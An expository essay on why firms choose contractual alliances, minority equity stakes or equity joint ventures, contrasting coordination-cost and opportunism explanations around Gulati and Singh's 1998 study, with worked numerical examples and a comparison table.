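# Coordination Costs and the Choice of Hierarchical Alliance Structures

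## Alliance forms and the two explanations of hierarchy before 1998

A strategic alliance is a lasting collaboration between firms that stay independent. Two companies may develop a drug together, share a factory or sell each other's products, while each keeps its own owners, managers and accounts. Alliances lie between a purchase on the open market, after which buyer and seller owe each other nothing, and a merger, after which only one firm remains. They multiplied in the last decades of the twentieth century, but many disappoint their members. *The Two Facets of Collaboration* (Gulati, Wohlgezogen and Zhelyazkov, 2012), a review of the research, cites studies with failure rates well above 50 percent.

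Partners in an alliance have to decide how much of a firm to build around their joint work. Some only sign a contract. Others buy shares in each other, or set up a company together with its own board and a manager who can give orders. Shared ownership and joint companies cost more than contracts, so economists and management scholars have long asked why firms choose them. The usual answer has been that shared ownership protects each firm against a partner that cheats. Organization scholars had another answer, which took much longer to reach research on alliances. They argued that closely connected work is hard to organize, even between honest partners, and that a chain of command makes it easier. Competing AI developers that want to do safety research together face the same choice, and whether they would need a joint company depends partly on which answer is right.

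### A contract, a minority stake or a joint company

In *Understanding Quasi-Integration*, McWilliams and Gray arrange the ways of linking two firms on a scale from pure market exchange to full ownership. A firm that moves towards ownership gains control over the joint work but gives up flexibility. Three positions on that scale matter for alliances.

A contractual alliance involves no shared ownership, but its contract can be very detailed. Sampson's *The Role of Lawyers in Strategic Alliances* collects clauses from agreements that firms had filed with the US securities regulator. In one, Ramtron and ULVAC, which were developing thin-film processes for computer memory, divided the work into phases, required Ramtron to supply at least 50 wafers a month, and named the project leader on each side. The clauses put nobody above both project leaders. Under this kind of agreement, each team still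 works for its own employer, and a partner can inspect only what the contract allows. Leaving is fairly easy because the partners have no joint company to wind up.

In a minority equity alliance, one or both partners buy a non-controlling stake in the other. McWilliams and Gray give the example of IBM, which became a minority owner of Geographic Systems Corporation. IBM entered the market for geographic information systems, and Geographic Systems got access to IBM's marketing and money. Such a stake creates no joint staff or management, but it gives the investor a shareholder's vote and access to the accounts, and investors often negotiate a board seat as well. Leaving the alliance then means finding a buyer for the shares, perhaps at a bad time. According to *Independent Perspectives Prove Effective in Resolving JV Disputes*, a guide from the consultancy Ankura, companies take minority stakes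 to demonstrate commitment and to align the partners' interests more closely.

An equity joint venture is a separate company that the partners create and own for their joint work. One of McWilliams and Gray's cases is Ponderay Newsprint, a venture to supply paper to five newspaper publishers. Such a venture has much of the structure of a firm, as Sampson's clauses illustrate. Every joint venture has a board with members from all the partners. SICPA Industries and Flex Products even required a unanimous vote of their joint committee before either firm had to perform any task. A manager below the board usually has day-to-day authority. In the venture between Parlex and Shanghai Radio Factory, this was a general manager whom the venture itself appointed and paid. Staff can also change employer. When Read-Rite and Sumitomo Metal set up a venture to make disk-drive heads, the people Sumitomo sent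 became the venture's employees, and Sumitomo could recall them only if the venture's president and the employee agreed.

A seat on the board also lets each partner monitor the work from inside and influence task assignments and promotions. The board also controls the profits. In the venture between Diodes Incorporated and Shanghai Kai Hong Electronics, it could suspend their yearly distribution. Sampson regards this power as a possible punishment for a partner that contributes too little, although the reason stated in the clause is long-term growth.

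An equity joint venture costs far more on average to negotiate and set up than a contract, and its joint board slows decisions down. Gulati and colleagues add the capital that the partners must commit and the cost of leaving. Firms still form equity joint ventures fairly often. Sampson reports that they made up 378 (41 percent) of 919 alliances that one commercial database recorded in telecommunications equipment and microelectronics in 1996.

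The features that make a joint venture more hierarchical than a contract are called hierarchical controls: a chain of command, standard procedures, and an internal way of settling disputes. Almost all of them can serve two purposes. A general manager with daily authority, for example, can catch a partner that is holding back its best engineers, but can also decide which of two honest teams has to change its design when the designs do not fit. An observer cannot tell from the form alone which purpose led the partners to choose it.

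### Cooperation problems and coordination problems

The terms that distinguish the two uses are more recent than the debate. Gulati and colleagues define cooperation as the joint pursuit of agreed goals "in a manner corresponding to a shared understanding about contributions and payoffs", and coordination as the "deliberate and orderly alignment or adjustment of partners' actions to achieve jointly ...". Cooperation problems arise when the partners' interests diverge, so that one of them may not contribute or share as agreed. Even partners who want the same thing can have a coordination problem, because they still have to fit their actions together and may fail to do so.

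Suppose one firm is building a device's hardware and another is building its software. If the software firm quietly assigns its least experienced people to save money, the partners have a cooperation problem. If both firms assign their best people, but the hardware team moves a sensor in March and the software team doesn't hear about it until May, they have a coordination problem. Better incentives would help with the first problem but do very little about the second.

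Cooperation fails when a firm shirks, takes more than its agreed share of knowledge or profit, or uses a strong bargaining position to reopen the terms, which economists call holdup. Coordination fails when somebody omits a crucial activity, when resources arrive at the wrong place or time, or when pieces that should complement each other turn out to be incompatible. Gulati and colleagues trace coordination failures to the limits of human attention and foresight, cultural differences between the partners, and the inertia of each firm's existing routines. When people divide up tasks, they tend to underestimate how much the tasks depend on each other. Senior managers and lawyers often look after the commitments that prevent cooperation failures, while lower-level managers and staff design and run the daily mechanics that prevent coordination failures.

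Coordination costs are the time, staff and delay that partners spend on fitting their tasks together, including the cost of mismatches. (Game theorists use "coordination failure" more broadly. The term in their work often covers cases in which nobody contributes to a joint effort that would benefit everyone, which Gulati and colleagues would call a cooperation problem.)

In a real alliance the distinction is less clear than the definitions suggest. No agreement spells out every expectation, and partners can honestly disagree about what they promised, so one may see a late delivery as shirking while the other sees it as a misunderstanding. This will matter for the evidence, because researchers who study alliances from the outside usually see the late delivery at most.

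### Thompson's three kinds of interdependence

How much coordination a task needs depends on how its parts are connected. The standard classification comes from the sociologist James D. Thompson's 1967 book *Organizations in Action*, which distinguishes three kinds of interdependence and pairs each with a method of coordination.

With pooled interdependence, people do their tasks separately and somebody adds up the results, as when each branch of a bank contributes to the bank's total profit. Standardization is enough, because if every branch follows the same rules, the results will fit together without the branches talking to each other. With sequential interdependence, the output of one task is the input of the next, as on an assembly line. This requires planning, since somebody has to draw up a schedule and keep to it. With reciprocal interdependence, each task's output keeps changing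 what the other must do, as when a surgeon and an anaesthetist work together during an operation. No rule or schedule written beforehand will cover this, so they need mutual adjustment, which means exchanging new information and changing course as they work. Mutual adjustment takes the most communication of the three methods and is the most costly.

A small example shows how quickly the burden grows. Two firms split a project of six tasks, with three tasks each. Each pair of tasks that depend directly on each other counts as one link.

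If the six tasks are pooled, there are no links between them. The firms agree on a format for the results and then work separately. If the tasks form a chain, there are five hand-offs. When one firm does tasks 1 to 3 and the other does tasks 4 to 6, only the hand-off from task 3 to task 4 crosses the boundary between the firms. If the tasks are fully reciprocal, every task is linked to every other, which makes 6 × 5 / 2 = 15 links. With the same division of tasks, three of these links lie within each firm and nine (3 × 3) cross the boundary.

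Doubling the project to twelve tasks, six for each firm, sharpens the contrast. A chain then has eleven hand-offs, and still only one crosses the boundary between the firms. Fully reciprocal tasks have 66 links, and 36 of them cross. In general, when *n* tasks are split evenly, a chain has one crossing and fully reciprocal tasks have *n*²/4.

The count is crude because it treats every link as equally hard to coordinate, although a link that changes daily clearly needs more coordination than one the partners settle once. Few real projects connect every task to every other. The count also assumes that the firms divide the chain sensibly. If two firms took alternate tasks, all five hand-offs would cross the boundary between them.

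Thompson drew a design rule from these differences. *The Propositions of James D. Thompson* (Nickols, 2019) lists his proposition that organizations group positions to minimize coordination costs. They first group reciprocally interdependent positions in local, "conditionally autonomous" units. If there are none, they group sequentially interdependent positions. If there are neither, they group people by similarity, which makes standardization easy.

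An equity joint venture closely resembles the group that Thompson prescribed for reciprocal tasks. It puts people who must keep adjusting to each other into one unit, under one manager, with some independence from the parents. But tight interdependence alone does not explain the hierarchy. Mutual adjustment is conversation between equals, and *Structure in 5's* (Mintzberg, 1980) lists direct supervision separately as a coordination mechanism. A further argument has to connect the two. It may be that nine cross-boundary links will produce conflicting adjustments, and that somebody has to decide quickly who gives way. Thompson also allowed for interdependence that grouping cannot contain. Organizations then rely on committees for the sequential part and on task forces or project groups for the reciprocal part, and firms can form either without exchanging shares.

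Thompson's book gave the field its theory of coordination costs, but he developed that theory for units inside one organization. He explained relations between organizations in terms of power. He argued that organizations that depend on each other try to manage the dependence through contracts, and that when contracts do not give them enough power, they "attempt to coalesce", a term that covers joint ventures. He did not apply his theory of coordination costs to the choice between a contract and a joint venture.

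### Equity as protection against the partner

Economists explained the choice of hierarchy with a theory of cheating. The theory goes back to Ronald Coase, who asked in 1937 why firms exist when people could buy everything on the market. He answered that using the market has its own costs, such as finding prices and negotiating and enforcing contracts, and that firms take over an activity when doing it internally is cheaper. From 1975 on, Oliver Williamson developed this idea into transaction cost economics. His main addition was opportunism, the pursuit of one's own interest by deceit or by breaking commitments. His argument requires only that some people are opportunistic and that nobody can reliably identify them beforehand.

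Opportunism does most harm where one side has made an investment that is worth little outside the relationship. McWilliams and Gray give the example of oil wells that serve a single pipeline. The well owners can bargain before they drill, but afterward the pipeline company can cut the price it pays because they cannot send the oil anywhere else. The owners can protect themselves by buying a share of the pipeline. If they hold 30 percent, then for every dollar they lose to a price cut, they get 30 cents back as shareholders, and the other shareholders gain only 70 cents. This reduces the temptation to cut the price but does not remove it, and McWilliams and Gray claim only that equity partially offsets the risk.

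In alliances, the asset at risk is often knowledge. During a site visit or a few months in a shared office, a partner can learn things the firm never agreed to share, and patents and copyrights protect only part of what a firm knows. Appropriation concerns are fears that a partner will take more than its agreed share of knowledge or profit. Oxley (1997), in *Appropriability Hazards and Governance in Strategic Alliances*, built a transaction-cost account around these concerns and treated the kind of trap in the oil-well example as one important case in a more general class of contractual hazards.

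According to this school, shared ownership protects the partners in three ways. Each partner's investment serves as a hostage, because both lose if the alliance collapses, and this makes their promises to behave more believable. Ownership also gives them a right to monitor the alliance through its board and books. Finally, their shares settle in advance how they will divide the gains, so they have less to haggle over.

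However, Sampson observes that sharing profits weakens the link between what a firm puts in and what it gets out. If a partner with half the shares spends one more dollar on effort and raises the venture's revenue by $1.50, it receives 75 cents and is worse off. It will therefore hold back any effort that brings in less than two dollars for each dollar spent. So profit-sharing is not a sufficient explanation by itself. It works only with the monitoring and the threat to the hostage.

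Protection against cheating alone does not explain why partners create a joint company instead of merging. In *A transaction costs theory of equity joint ventures*, Hennart (1988) explained this by distinguishing two types. In a "scale" joint venture, the parents want to avoid a badly working market for some input, but efficient production is too large for any of them to own outright. The newsprint venture of the five publishers seems to fit this type. In a "link" joint venture, each parent holds something, typically know-how, that it cannot easily sell separately, and buying the partner to get it would leave the buyer with a second firm to manage. In the same year, Kogut (1988) compared transaction costs with strategic behaviour as motives for joint ventures and proposed organizational learning as a third.

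The evidence seemed to support the transaction cost economists. Gary Pisano's 1989 study of biotechnology found, in Sampson's summary, that alliances covering more than one type of activity were more likely to use equity than alliances covering one, and Oxley's 1997 study found the same. Work that combines development with manufacturing and marketing is harder to specify in a contract and to check, so fear of opportunism should push such partners towards equity. Ranjay Gulati's own 1995 work also seemed to support this explanation. Firms that had allied before, or that came from the same country, were less likely to choose a joint venture, which makes sense if trust had replaced some of the protection that equity provides.

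Some of this evidence fits both explanations. An alliance that combines three activities is harder to police, but it is also harder to coordinate because there are more tasks to fit together. Firms that have worked together before trust each other more, but they have also learned each other's routines. The better evidence for the opportunism explanation is Oxley's 1999 finding, as Sampson reports it, that partners in international alliances have less need of joint ventures where intellectual property rights are stronger. Patent law doesn't obviously make it easier for two engineering teams to coordinate, so this result is hard to explain without appropriation concerns. It shows that fear of the partner is one reason firms use equity, but not whether it is the only one.

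### Hierarchy as a way of getting work done

Management writers of the early twentieth century explained hierarchy differently, with little reference to cheating. They argued that clear lines of authority and written procedures let many people finish a complicated job together. Chester Barnard published the classic statement of this view in 1938. Gulati and colleagues point out that this was only a year after Coase's article, so the two explanations are about equally old.

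Jay Galbraith gave the older idea a mechanism in the 1970s. He argued that the more uncertain a task is, the more information people have to process while doing it, because they cannot settle everything beforehand. Rules cover the situations that somebody foresaw, and people pass other cases up to a manager who can see both sides of the problem. This works as long as exceptions are rare. As they become more frequent, the manager becomes a bottleneck, and the organization must either reduce the need for information, for example by making units more self-contained, or add capacity to handle it, for example through direct contact between units.

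Applied to an alliance, the argument gives a reason for hierarchy that is unrelated to distrust. In a purely contractual alliance, the partners have no common superior to resolve an unforeseen problem, so it must be passed up one firm, across to the other and down again. Each of the nine cross-boundary links in the six-task example can send a problem along this route, which a joint venture's general manager shortens. But Galbraith's reasoning also limits the case for hierarchy, because very uncertain and tightly connected work will overload a single manager. Later organization scholars agreed that stricter authority alone does not make coordination effective and that the right structure depends on the task.

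Contracts can also create hierarchy without ownership. The sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe studied the Norwegian offshore oil industry, where an operator and many contractors build enormous structures under uncertainty. The operator does not own the contractors, but the work does not resemble a series of market purchases. In *Organization Theory and Project Management* (1985), Stinchcombe explained this by five hierarchical features that the parties write into their contracts. A contract can give one side authority to issue orders, for instance to change the design halfway through. It can also set up incentives other than the price, lay down standard operating procedures, provide for settling disputes without a court, and set prices by a formula, such as cost plus a margin, for unforeseen work that has no market price.

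Stinchcombe's list made hierarchy a matter of degree rather than a yes-or-no property, since any alliance could be assessed by how many of the five elements it contained and how much of each. The list also made it harder to explain equity by coordination needs. If a contract can supply a chain of command, partners who only want their tasks to fit have less reason to form a joint company. Lawyers have since made extensive use of this possibility, and Bernstein and Peterson, in *Managerial Contracting*, find eighteen such elements in modern supply agreements.

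Bruce Kogut's 1988 article had put learning among the motives for joint ventures. In the 1990s he and Udo Zander went further, arguing that firms would exist even if nobody cheated. On their view, people in one firm coordinate more easily because they share a language, habits and a sense of belonging, which help them pass on and combine knowledge that is hard to write down. This advantage is weaker in an alliance because, as Gulati and colleagues note, staff identify with their parent company as well as with the partnership, and authority is divided. A joint venture can presumably rebuild some of the advantage by giving people one employer and one workplace, though a new company does not start with a common culture.

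These ideas were all in print by 1996, but research on alliances made little use of them. Where it did consider coordination, it tended to treat opportunism as the main constraint. Clemons and Row, in *Information Technology and Industrial Cooperation*, for example, recognised that firms cooperate to coordinate their activities more closely. But they argued that closer coordination exposes a firm to opportunistic behaviour by its partner, and that this risk, rather than coordination costs themselves, limits how much coordination the partners can achieve.

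Thompson's propositions suggest why the two explanations were difficult to tell apart. An organization can judge a unit by whether it follows the rules when rules govern the work, and by whether it meets its quota when a schedule does. For work that runs on mutual adjustment, Nickols lists only one measure, the confidence that neighbouring units express. The tasks that are hardest to coordinate are therefore also the ones in which a partner could most easily shirk unnoticed, so both theories predict that partners will use equity for them. Researchers mostly attributed this use of equity to fear of opportunism until Gulati and Singh (1998), in *The architecture of cooperation*, tested anticipated coordination costs alongside appropriation concerns.

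## Gulati and Singh's 1998 argument and its test

Gulati and Singh wanted to know why firms use a contract for some alliances and set up a joint company for others. They kept the older explanation, appropriation concerns, which is that firms fear losing knowledge or profit to a partner. To this they added coordination costs, which rise the more closely the partners' work is connected. Their argument implies that even two firms that trust each other completely might have reason to set up a joint company.

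### Why honest partners might pay for hierarchy

Gulati and Singh trace coordination costs to the dependence between tasks done by different firms, and to the complexity of the activities that the partners still have to complete, jointly or individually. The dependence arises as soon as the partners decide who will do what, before any joint work begins. Work that each firm does alone can therefore add to coordination costs. Suppose one company is testing a new drug on patients while another is developing the tablet. Even if the two teams never share a laboratory, the tablet team has to change its recipe if the trial shows that patients need a higher dose. The new tablet may then dissolve at a different rate, which affects the trial.

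Partners who foresee this can also foresee some of the coordination costs. Even when neither firm acts in bad faith, somebody has to report the new dose and decide whether the trial waits for the new tablet, and the firms need a way to settle disagreements. Uncertainty raises these costs, because partners who can't predict the results of their own work can't schedule the other side's work around them. Gulati and colleagues, who restated the argument in 2012, distinguish the efficiency of coordination (what the arrangements cost to design and run) from its effectiveness (whether the partners' actions fit together). A weekly call between the two teams is easy to arrange and run, but it achieves little if nobody on the call can approve a change of recipe.

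Hierarchical controls are supposed to help on both counts. Gulati and colleagues write that a joint venture gives the partners an authority structure that can enforce decisions, dedicated staff, and a chance to devise procedures suited to their alliance. They credit Gulati and Singh with the point that such controls compensate for people's limited foresight and attention. A tablet developer who stays with the parent company has other products to work on and may overlook a message about dosage. In a joint venture, the drug is that developer's whole job, a standing procedure can require the trial team to report every dose change within a day, and a general manager can decide whether the trial waits.

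A joint venture also takes more staff time to set up and run than a contract, so the partners should form one only if they expect it to save more time than that. The six-task project from the previous section illustrates this with invented numbers. Nine links cross the boundary between the firms if the tasks are fully reciprocal, and one if they form a chain. Suppose the project lasts three years, each crossing link produces one unforeseen problem a month, and neither firm expects the other to cheat. Under a contract the partners need ten staff-days to sort out a problem, and under a joint venture's manager they need four. The reciprocal project will have 9 × 36 = 324 problems, so the joint venture saves 324 × 6 = 1,944 staff-days. The chain will have 36 problems, so it saves only 216. If a joint venture takes 1,000 more staff-days than a contract to set up and run, it saves time overall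 on the reciprocal project but not on the chain.

Fear of the partner enters as a separate term. Let *N* be the number of problems the partners expect, *s* the saving on each, *A* the expected loss from appropriation that a joint venture would prevent, and *F* the extra cost of the joint venture. The partners should then choose the joint venture when

*N* × *s* + *A* > *F*.

Transaction cost economists concentrated on *A*, whereas the coordination argument concerns *N* × *s* and implies that this term can exceed *F* even when *A* is zero. The two terms can also be added together. If the partners in the chain expect a joint venture to prevent losses worth 900 staff-days, the total is 1,116, and they should form one even though neither reason would be sufficient alone. It then makes little sense to ask which of the two motives explains the joint venture.

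The most doubtful quantity in the example is *s*, because the example assumes that a manager resolves every problem faster than two project leaders would, however many problems there are. But if the manager becomes overloaded, as Galbraith describes, *s* may shrink or even turn negative just when *N* is largest. Gulati and colleagues leave open whether formal hierarchy is always the best choice for alliances that need a lot of coordination, or whether partners would do better with informal and flexible structures, or with ones more closely integrated with the parent firms. If either alternative works better, heavy interdependence would still raise coordination costs, but equity would not be the remedy.

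### Ranking the forms

To test the argument, Gulati and Singh classified alliance structures by the magnitude of their hierarchical controls. Equity joint ventures rank highest, followed by minority equity alliances and then contractual alliances. This ranking allows a more precise prediction than "interdependent partners use equity." Partners should choose more hierarchical structures as expected coordination costs or appropriation concerns rise.

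Ranking alliances by legal form is rough because it treats all contracts alike. The ranking holds at best on average, since a contract with many of Stinchcombe's hierarchical elements may create more hierarchy than a loosely run joint venture.

The minority stake fits the coordination argument least well. Shareholder rights help the investor monitor its partner, but they help much less with daily work. A board that meets a few times a year can settle a large dispute, but it is unlikely to rule on a tablet recipe, and the two teams still have no common superior. If partners cared only about coordination, most would probably go straight from a contract to a joint venture once their tasks became interdependent enough. Partners who worried mainly about each other's honesty would have more use for a minority stake. Grouping minority stakes with joint ventures would hide this difference, which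 is a good reason to keep the three forms separate.

### What the two explanations predict

The two explanations lead to the same prediction for many alliances, most obviously those involving research and development. Gulati and colleagues concede that research-intensive partners may prefer joint ventures because they find each other's work hard to monitor, or because they expect complex and ambiguous interdependencies. They call for research that separates the two mechanisms.

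Complementary resources are more revealing because they may affect cooperation and coordination differently. Two firms are complementary when each has something valuable that the other lacks, as when one knows chemistry and the other knows how to run trials. Firms that need each other have more reason to behave, so complementarity may reduce the fear of cheating. But Gulati and colleagues reason that it also makes each partner's tasks more specialized, which increases the dependence between them, and that partners with dissimilar resources struggle to understand each other's contributions. Very complementary partners might therefore have more to coordinate. If they chose joint ventures particularly often, fear of cheating would be a poor explanation.

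The coordination argument applies directly only to the interdependence of tasks. Gulati and colleagues distinguish this from "resource interdependence", in which each partner's benefits depend on what the other contributes. A firm that licenses a crucial patent from another depends heavily on its partner, but once it has the licence, the two may have hardly anything to coordinate. Resource interdependence can also make cheating more harmful, because each partner needs what the other might withhold.

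Earlier alliances between the partners make a joint venture less likely, but this effect is harder to attribute to one variable in the inequality, because trust reduces *A* and familiarity with each other's routines reduces *s*. A study that measures only the number of earlier alliances can't separate the two contributions.

Reputation may be a better guide, because a firm can have a good reputation with partners it has never worked with. Gulati and colleagues cite 2007 research by Robinson and Stuart, which found that firms close to each other in the alliance network are also less likely to use joint ventures. This is usually interpreted to mean that news of bad behaviour travels quickly among firms with common partners, which deters cheating. It is less clear why common partners would help two firms coordinate their engineering schedules, though the firms may pick up similar standards.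 The finding therefore supports the view that firms use equity partly as protection against cheating, but it does not weaken the coordination argument.

Scholars also disagree about whether any alliance is free from the fear of cheating. Transaction cost economists typically recommend caution towards every partner. Many sociologists and psychologists believe that opportunism varies between firms and situations, and that a firm's past conduct helps to predict it. If every partner warrants caution, as the economists assume, *A* is never quite zero and the coordination argument's honest partners are hypothetical. The argument can still be tested, because it also implies that among alliances with similar appropriation concerns, those with more interdependent tasks should be more hierarchical.

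### Twenty years of alliance announcements

Gulati and Singh tested their hypotheses on alliance announcements in three worldwide industries over a 20-year period. Researchers can collect announcements for many firms and countries. Announcements also date from when the partners chose the alliance's form, so researchers don't have to rely on people remembering years later why a deal took the form it did. Pisano's 1989 study covered only biotechnology. Using three industries makes it less likely that a pattern reflects the habits of one of them.

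The twenty-year period also has a drawback, because the same two firms may announce several alliances in that time, and their later choices will partly reflect what they learned from the earlier ones. Such alliances are not independent evidence, which is one reason the history between the partners matters for any analysis of this kind.

To separate the two motives, the test needs some alliances with closely connected tasks and little knowledge to steal, and others with valuable secrets and loosely connected tasks. If every project with interdependent tasks also exposed valuable knowledge, no statistical method could tell the motives apart. The results would count against the coordination argument if interdependence made no difference to the alliance's form after controlling for appropriation concerns, and against the opportunism explanation if appropriation concerns made no difference after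 controlling for interdependence.

Gulati and Singh report in their abstract that the magnitude of hierarchical controls "is influenced by the anticipated coordination costs and by expected appropriation concerns". This supports both the coordination explanation they added and the appropriation explanation they took from economists. Gulati and colleagues later cited the study, with other work, for the view that firms choose more formal governance when tasks are very uncertain and interdependent.

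This finding indicates that both influences exist, but the abstract does not estimate their size. We therefore cannot tell from it which matters more, or whether coordination costs change many decisions or only a few close ones. The inequality gives some reason to expect that the answer varies. Where *A* alone already exceeds *F*, the partners will form a joint venture regardless of any extra interdependence. Interdependence should matter most where the other considerations are nearly balanced.

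### From the announcement to the cost

The finding concerns anticipated coordination costs, which announcements do not report directly. An announcement may describe what the partners plan to do and what each will contribute, but it does not record how many problems they expected or how many days they thought each would take. A researcher who works from announcements has to infer interdependence from the described activities, then treat it as a sign of expected coordination costs. Announcements also show resource interdependence better than task interdependence. A press release will normally mention that one firm brings a compound and the other a sales force, but rarely that a change of dose forces a change of recipe.

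The partners themselves may also not foresee the costs well, because people easily overlook connections between tasks. In the numerical example, partners who notice only four of the nine links will expect a joint venture to save 4 × 36 × 6 = 864 staff-days. This is less than the 1,000 extra staff-days it requires, so they will sign a contract and end up 944 staff-days worse off than with a joint venture. The division of labour inside firms makes such mistakes more likely, because the people who know how the tasks interlock often work several levels below those who negotiate the deal.

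Limited foresight and attention are among the reasons partners need hierarchical controls, yet partners must look ahead fairly well to choose those controls for reasons of coordination. The two claims are compatible if partners can tell that a project will be troublesome without knowing what the trouble will be. A firm may well know from experience, for example, that joint development always brings surprises. In that case, the theory explains a general preference for hierarchy in certain kinds of project, but it is less convincing as an account of partners calculating carefully for each alliance.

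Guerras and Montoro (2004) studied coordination more directly, asking how much partners in international research and development agreements coordinated and by what means. The type of interdependence was related to both, which supports the part of the argument that leads from connected tasks to more coordination. However, the partners used informal mechanisms more than formal ones. That weakens the claim that they need hierarchy, at least for research, where tasks should be among the most interdependent. Incompatible objectives were also related to the degree of coordination and the mechanisms used. Diverging interests belong to the cooperation problem, so the study did not find coordination neatly separated from conflict between the partners.

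Hierarchy may also lead to interdependence, rather than the reverse. In the coordination argument, partners discover how their tasks are connected and then respond. Gulati and colleagues point out that technology only partly determines these connections, and that partners negotiate some of them. Two firms might want a joint venture for an unrelated reason, such as a government's requirement for a local company. Because their engineers will share a building, the firms can give them tightly connected work. An observer would then find interdependence and hierarchy together, although the hierarchy came first.

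Another difficulty is that announcements omit the alliances firms decided against. A firm that expects heavy coordination costs can look for a partner with similar standards, a similar culture or a reputation for managing alliances well, or it can drop the idea, instead of using equity. Gulati and colleagues think that some known patterns in partner choice may reflect such concerns. They also mention studies in which firms preferred partners that were neither too similar nor too different, which would give them some complementarity without excessive coordination costs. If firms avoid the worst combinations, the sample will contain too few of them, and the link between coordination costs and hierarchy may look weaker than it is. This error would work against the hypothesis, so it gives no reason to dismiss a positive result.

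Finally, an announcement shows which form the partners chose, but not how well it worked. Their choice is evidence that hierarchy reduces coordination costs only if firms usually choose well. The high failure rates of alliances make this a risky assumption, and Gulati and colleagues cite evidence that firms sometimes choose structures that later turn out to be inappropriate. Partners may have copied the form of their last deal, or followed a widespread belief among managers that complicated projects need a joint company. Such a belief would produce the same pattern in the announcements whether or not it was true. Testing whether hierarchy reduces coordination costs would require data from inside the alliances, such as delays and repeated work in similar projects under different forms.

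## Attempts to separate coordination from opportunism

Work that is hard to coordinate usually also gives a partner the chance to cheat. This creates an identification problem. Coordination and opportunism would produce the same pattern in the data, so a larger sample of the same kind does not help to tell them apart.

Both theories predict joint ventures in the familiar cases: joint research, alliances that combine several activities, and alliances involving complex technology. Work on complex technology is hard to divide cleanly and to describe in a contract.

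Sampson, in *The Cost of Misaligned Governance in R&D Alliances* (2004), used several measures that could reflect either the risk of opportunism or the need for coordination. She studied 464 research and development alliances that telecommunications equipment firms began between 1991 and 1993, of which 65 (14 percent) were equity joint ventures. Partners chose this form more often when there were more than two of them and when their national cultures differed more. Aiming at next-generation technology raised the chance of a joint venture by about 16 percentage points compared with a moderately ambitious project. Sampson interprets most of these results as signs that a contract would not have controlled cheating, but each could just as well mean that the partners had more to coordinate. She was surprised that projects of narrow scope also had more joint ventures, and she suggests that they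 needed more coordination because more of them crossed national borders.

Her measures of the legal system are less ambiguous. Partners from countries with weaker courts and a weaker rule of law chose joint ventures more often. Like Oxley's 1999 finding on intellectual property, this suggests that firms feared being cheated by their partners. Patent law also had a significant effect until she added the general legal measures. That slightly weakens the case for Oxley's earlier emphasis on intellectual property, but not the case for fear of cheating.

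In their review of alliance design, Gulati and colleagues concede that the two theories' predictions overlap, and they cite some studies on both sides. They use Mesquita and Brush (2008), for example, as evidence both that firms protect investments that are worth little elsewhere and that firms choose more formal governance for uncertain and interdependent tasks. They include a 2005 study by Gulati, Lawrence and Puranam among the newer work that treats joint ventures and detailed contracts as answers to coordination problems too. The review also points out that a joint venture gives the partners' contact a clear focus, which helps them work together, while keeping the rest of each firm out of the other's sight.

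### A test with four kinds of alliance

A fair test needs alliances in which one cause is strong and the other weak. The appropriation hazard is the actual danger behind appropriation concerns, meaning how much a partner could take and how hard that would be to stop. The table arranges four examples by this hazard and by how interdependent the tasks are. Gulati and colleagues mention all four but do not arrange them this way.

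| | Low appropriation hazard | High appropriation hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Low interdependence | Example: two firms promote a product together. Opportunism theory: contract. Coordination theory: contract. | Example: one firm transfers know-how to another. Opportunism theory: joint venture. Coordination theory: contract. |
| High interdependence | Example: a manufacturer and a shipping company integrate their logistics. Opportunism theory: contract. Coordination theory: joint venture. | Example: two firms do exploratory research together. Opportunism theory: joint venture. Coordination theory: joint venture. |

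Promotion deals and exploratory research cannot distinguish the coordination theory from the opportunism theory, because both predict the same form for each. Know-how transfers could do so if each theory were meant as a complete explanation. But Gulati and Singh accepted that fear of losing knowledge leads firms to hierarchy, so joint ventures for know-how transfers would not count against them. The logistics alliances test the role of coordination costs, which Gulati and Singh added to the older explanation, because the partners have a lot to coordinate but little to steal. If joint ventures are no more common among these alliances than among promotion deals, coordination costs alone do not lead firms to share ownership.

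Such a test needs many logistics alliances, and an ordinary sample may contain very few. Suppose a researcher has 200 alliances: 90 promotion deals, 90 research alliances, ten know-how transfers and ten logistics alliances. Joint ventures make up 10 percent of the promotion deals and 40 percent of the research alliances. The researcher should expect one joint venture among the ten logistics alliances if only fear of cheating matters, and four if only coordination matters. Finding two would do little to distinguish the theories, since that result has a probability of 19 percent under the opportunism theory and 12 percent under the coordination theory. The 180 promotion deals and research alliances would not help, because the two theories agree on them.

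Gulati and Singh also assumed that the two kinds of problem arise independently, which the 2012 review finds too simple. A strict ownership clause that keeps knowledge from leaking may also keep two research teams from telling each other what they need to know. Partners who trust each other can change a working arrangement more easily because nobody suspects a hidden motive, so distrust can raise coordination costs. In the numerical example of the previous section, a joint venture saved six staff-days on each problem. If suspicion adds five days to every problem under a contract, and none under a joint venture's manager, the saving rises to eleven days per problem, or from 216 to 396 staff-days across the 36 problems in the chain of tasks. The additional 180 staff-days come from distrust, but the partners would experience them as slow coordination. Even perfect data on exploratory research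 would therefore not show how much of the demand for hierarchy comes from concern about coordination and how much from concern about opportunism.

Oxley and Sampson (2004), in *The Scope and Governance of International R&D Alliances*, argue that interdependence itself increases the risk of opportunism, because it requires closer contact and makes it harder for a partner to claim what it contributed. If this were always true, no alliance could combine high interdependence with a low risk of opportunism, and no test could separate the effects of coordination costs from those of opportunism.

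However, contact is dangerous only if the partner can use what it sees. A shipping company may learn a great deal about a manufacturer's schedules without being able to make the product. Investments tailored to one partner are a more serious worry. If a manufacturer rebuilds its warehouse software around one shipping company, the software is of little use with any other, and the shipping company could exploit this by raising its prices. If both firms make such investments, each has something to lose, which Gulati and colleagues cite as a reason why integrated systems can restrain opportunism. High interdependence and low hazard can therefore occur together, most plausibly between partners that do not compete and have invested about equally.

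### Rivals that keep their work apart

The table also takes the interdependence of the tasks as given, although partners partly choose it. Oxley and Sampson studied this choice in 208 research and development alliances that began in 1996, each with at least one firm from electronics or telecommunications equipment. The partners could limit themselves to research and development or also manufacture or market the product together. Much of the research on product development finds that new products reach the market sooner when design and manufacturing overlap and their staff talk constantly, which gives partners a good practical reason to do more together. Yet 63 percent of the alliances stayed with research and development alone.

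Oxley and Sampson attribute this to what partners can learn from each other. Almost any research alliance reveals hints about a firm's strategy, figures a rival can use as benchmarks, and the names of people worth hiring. Partners can protect most of their other knowledge by dividing the project into parts, working on them separately and combining them at the end. This is much harder in joint manufacturing or marketing, which exposes the skills and routines a firm uses every day.

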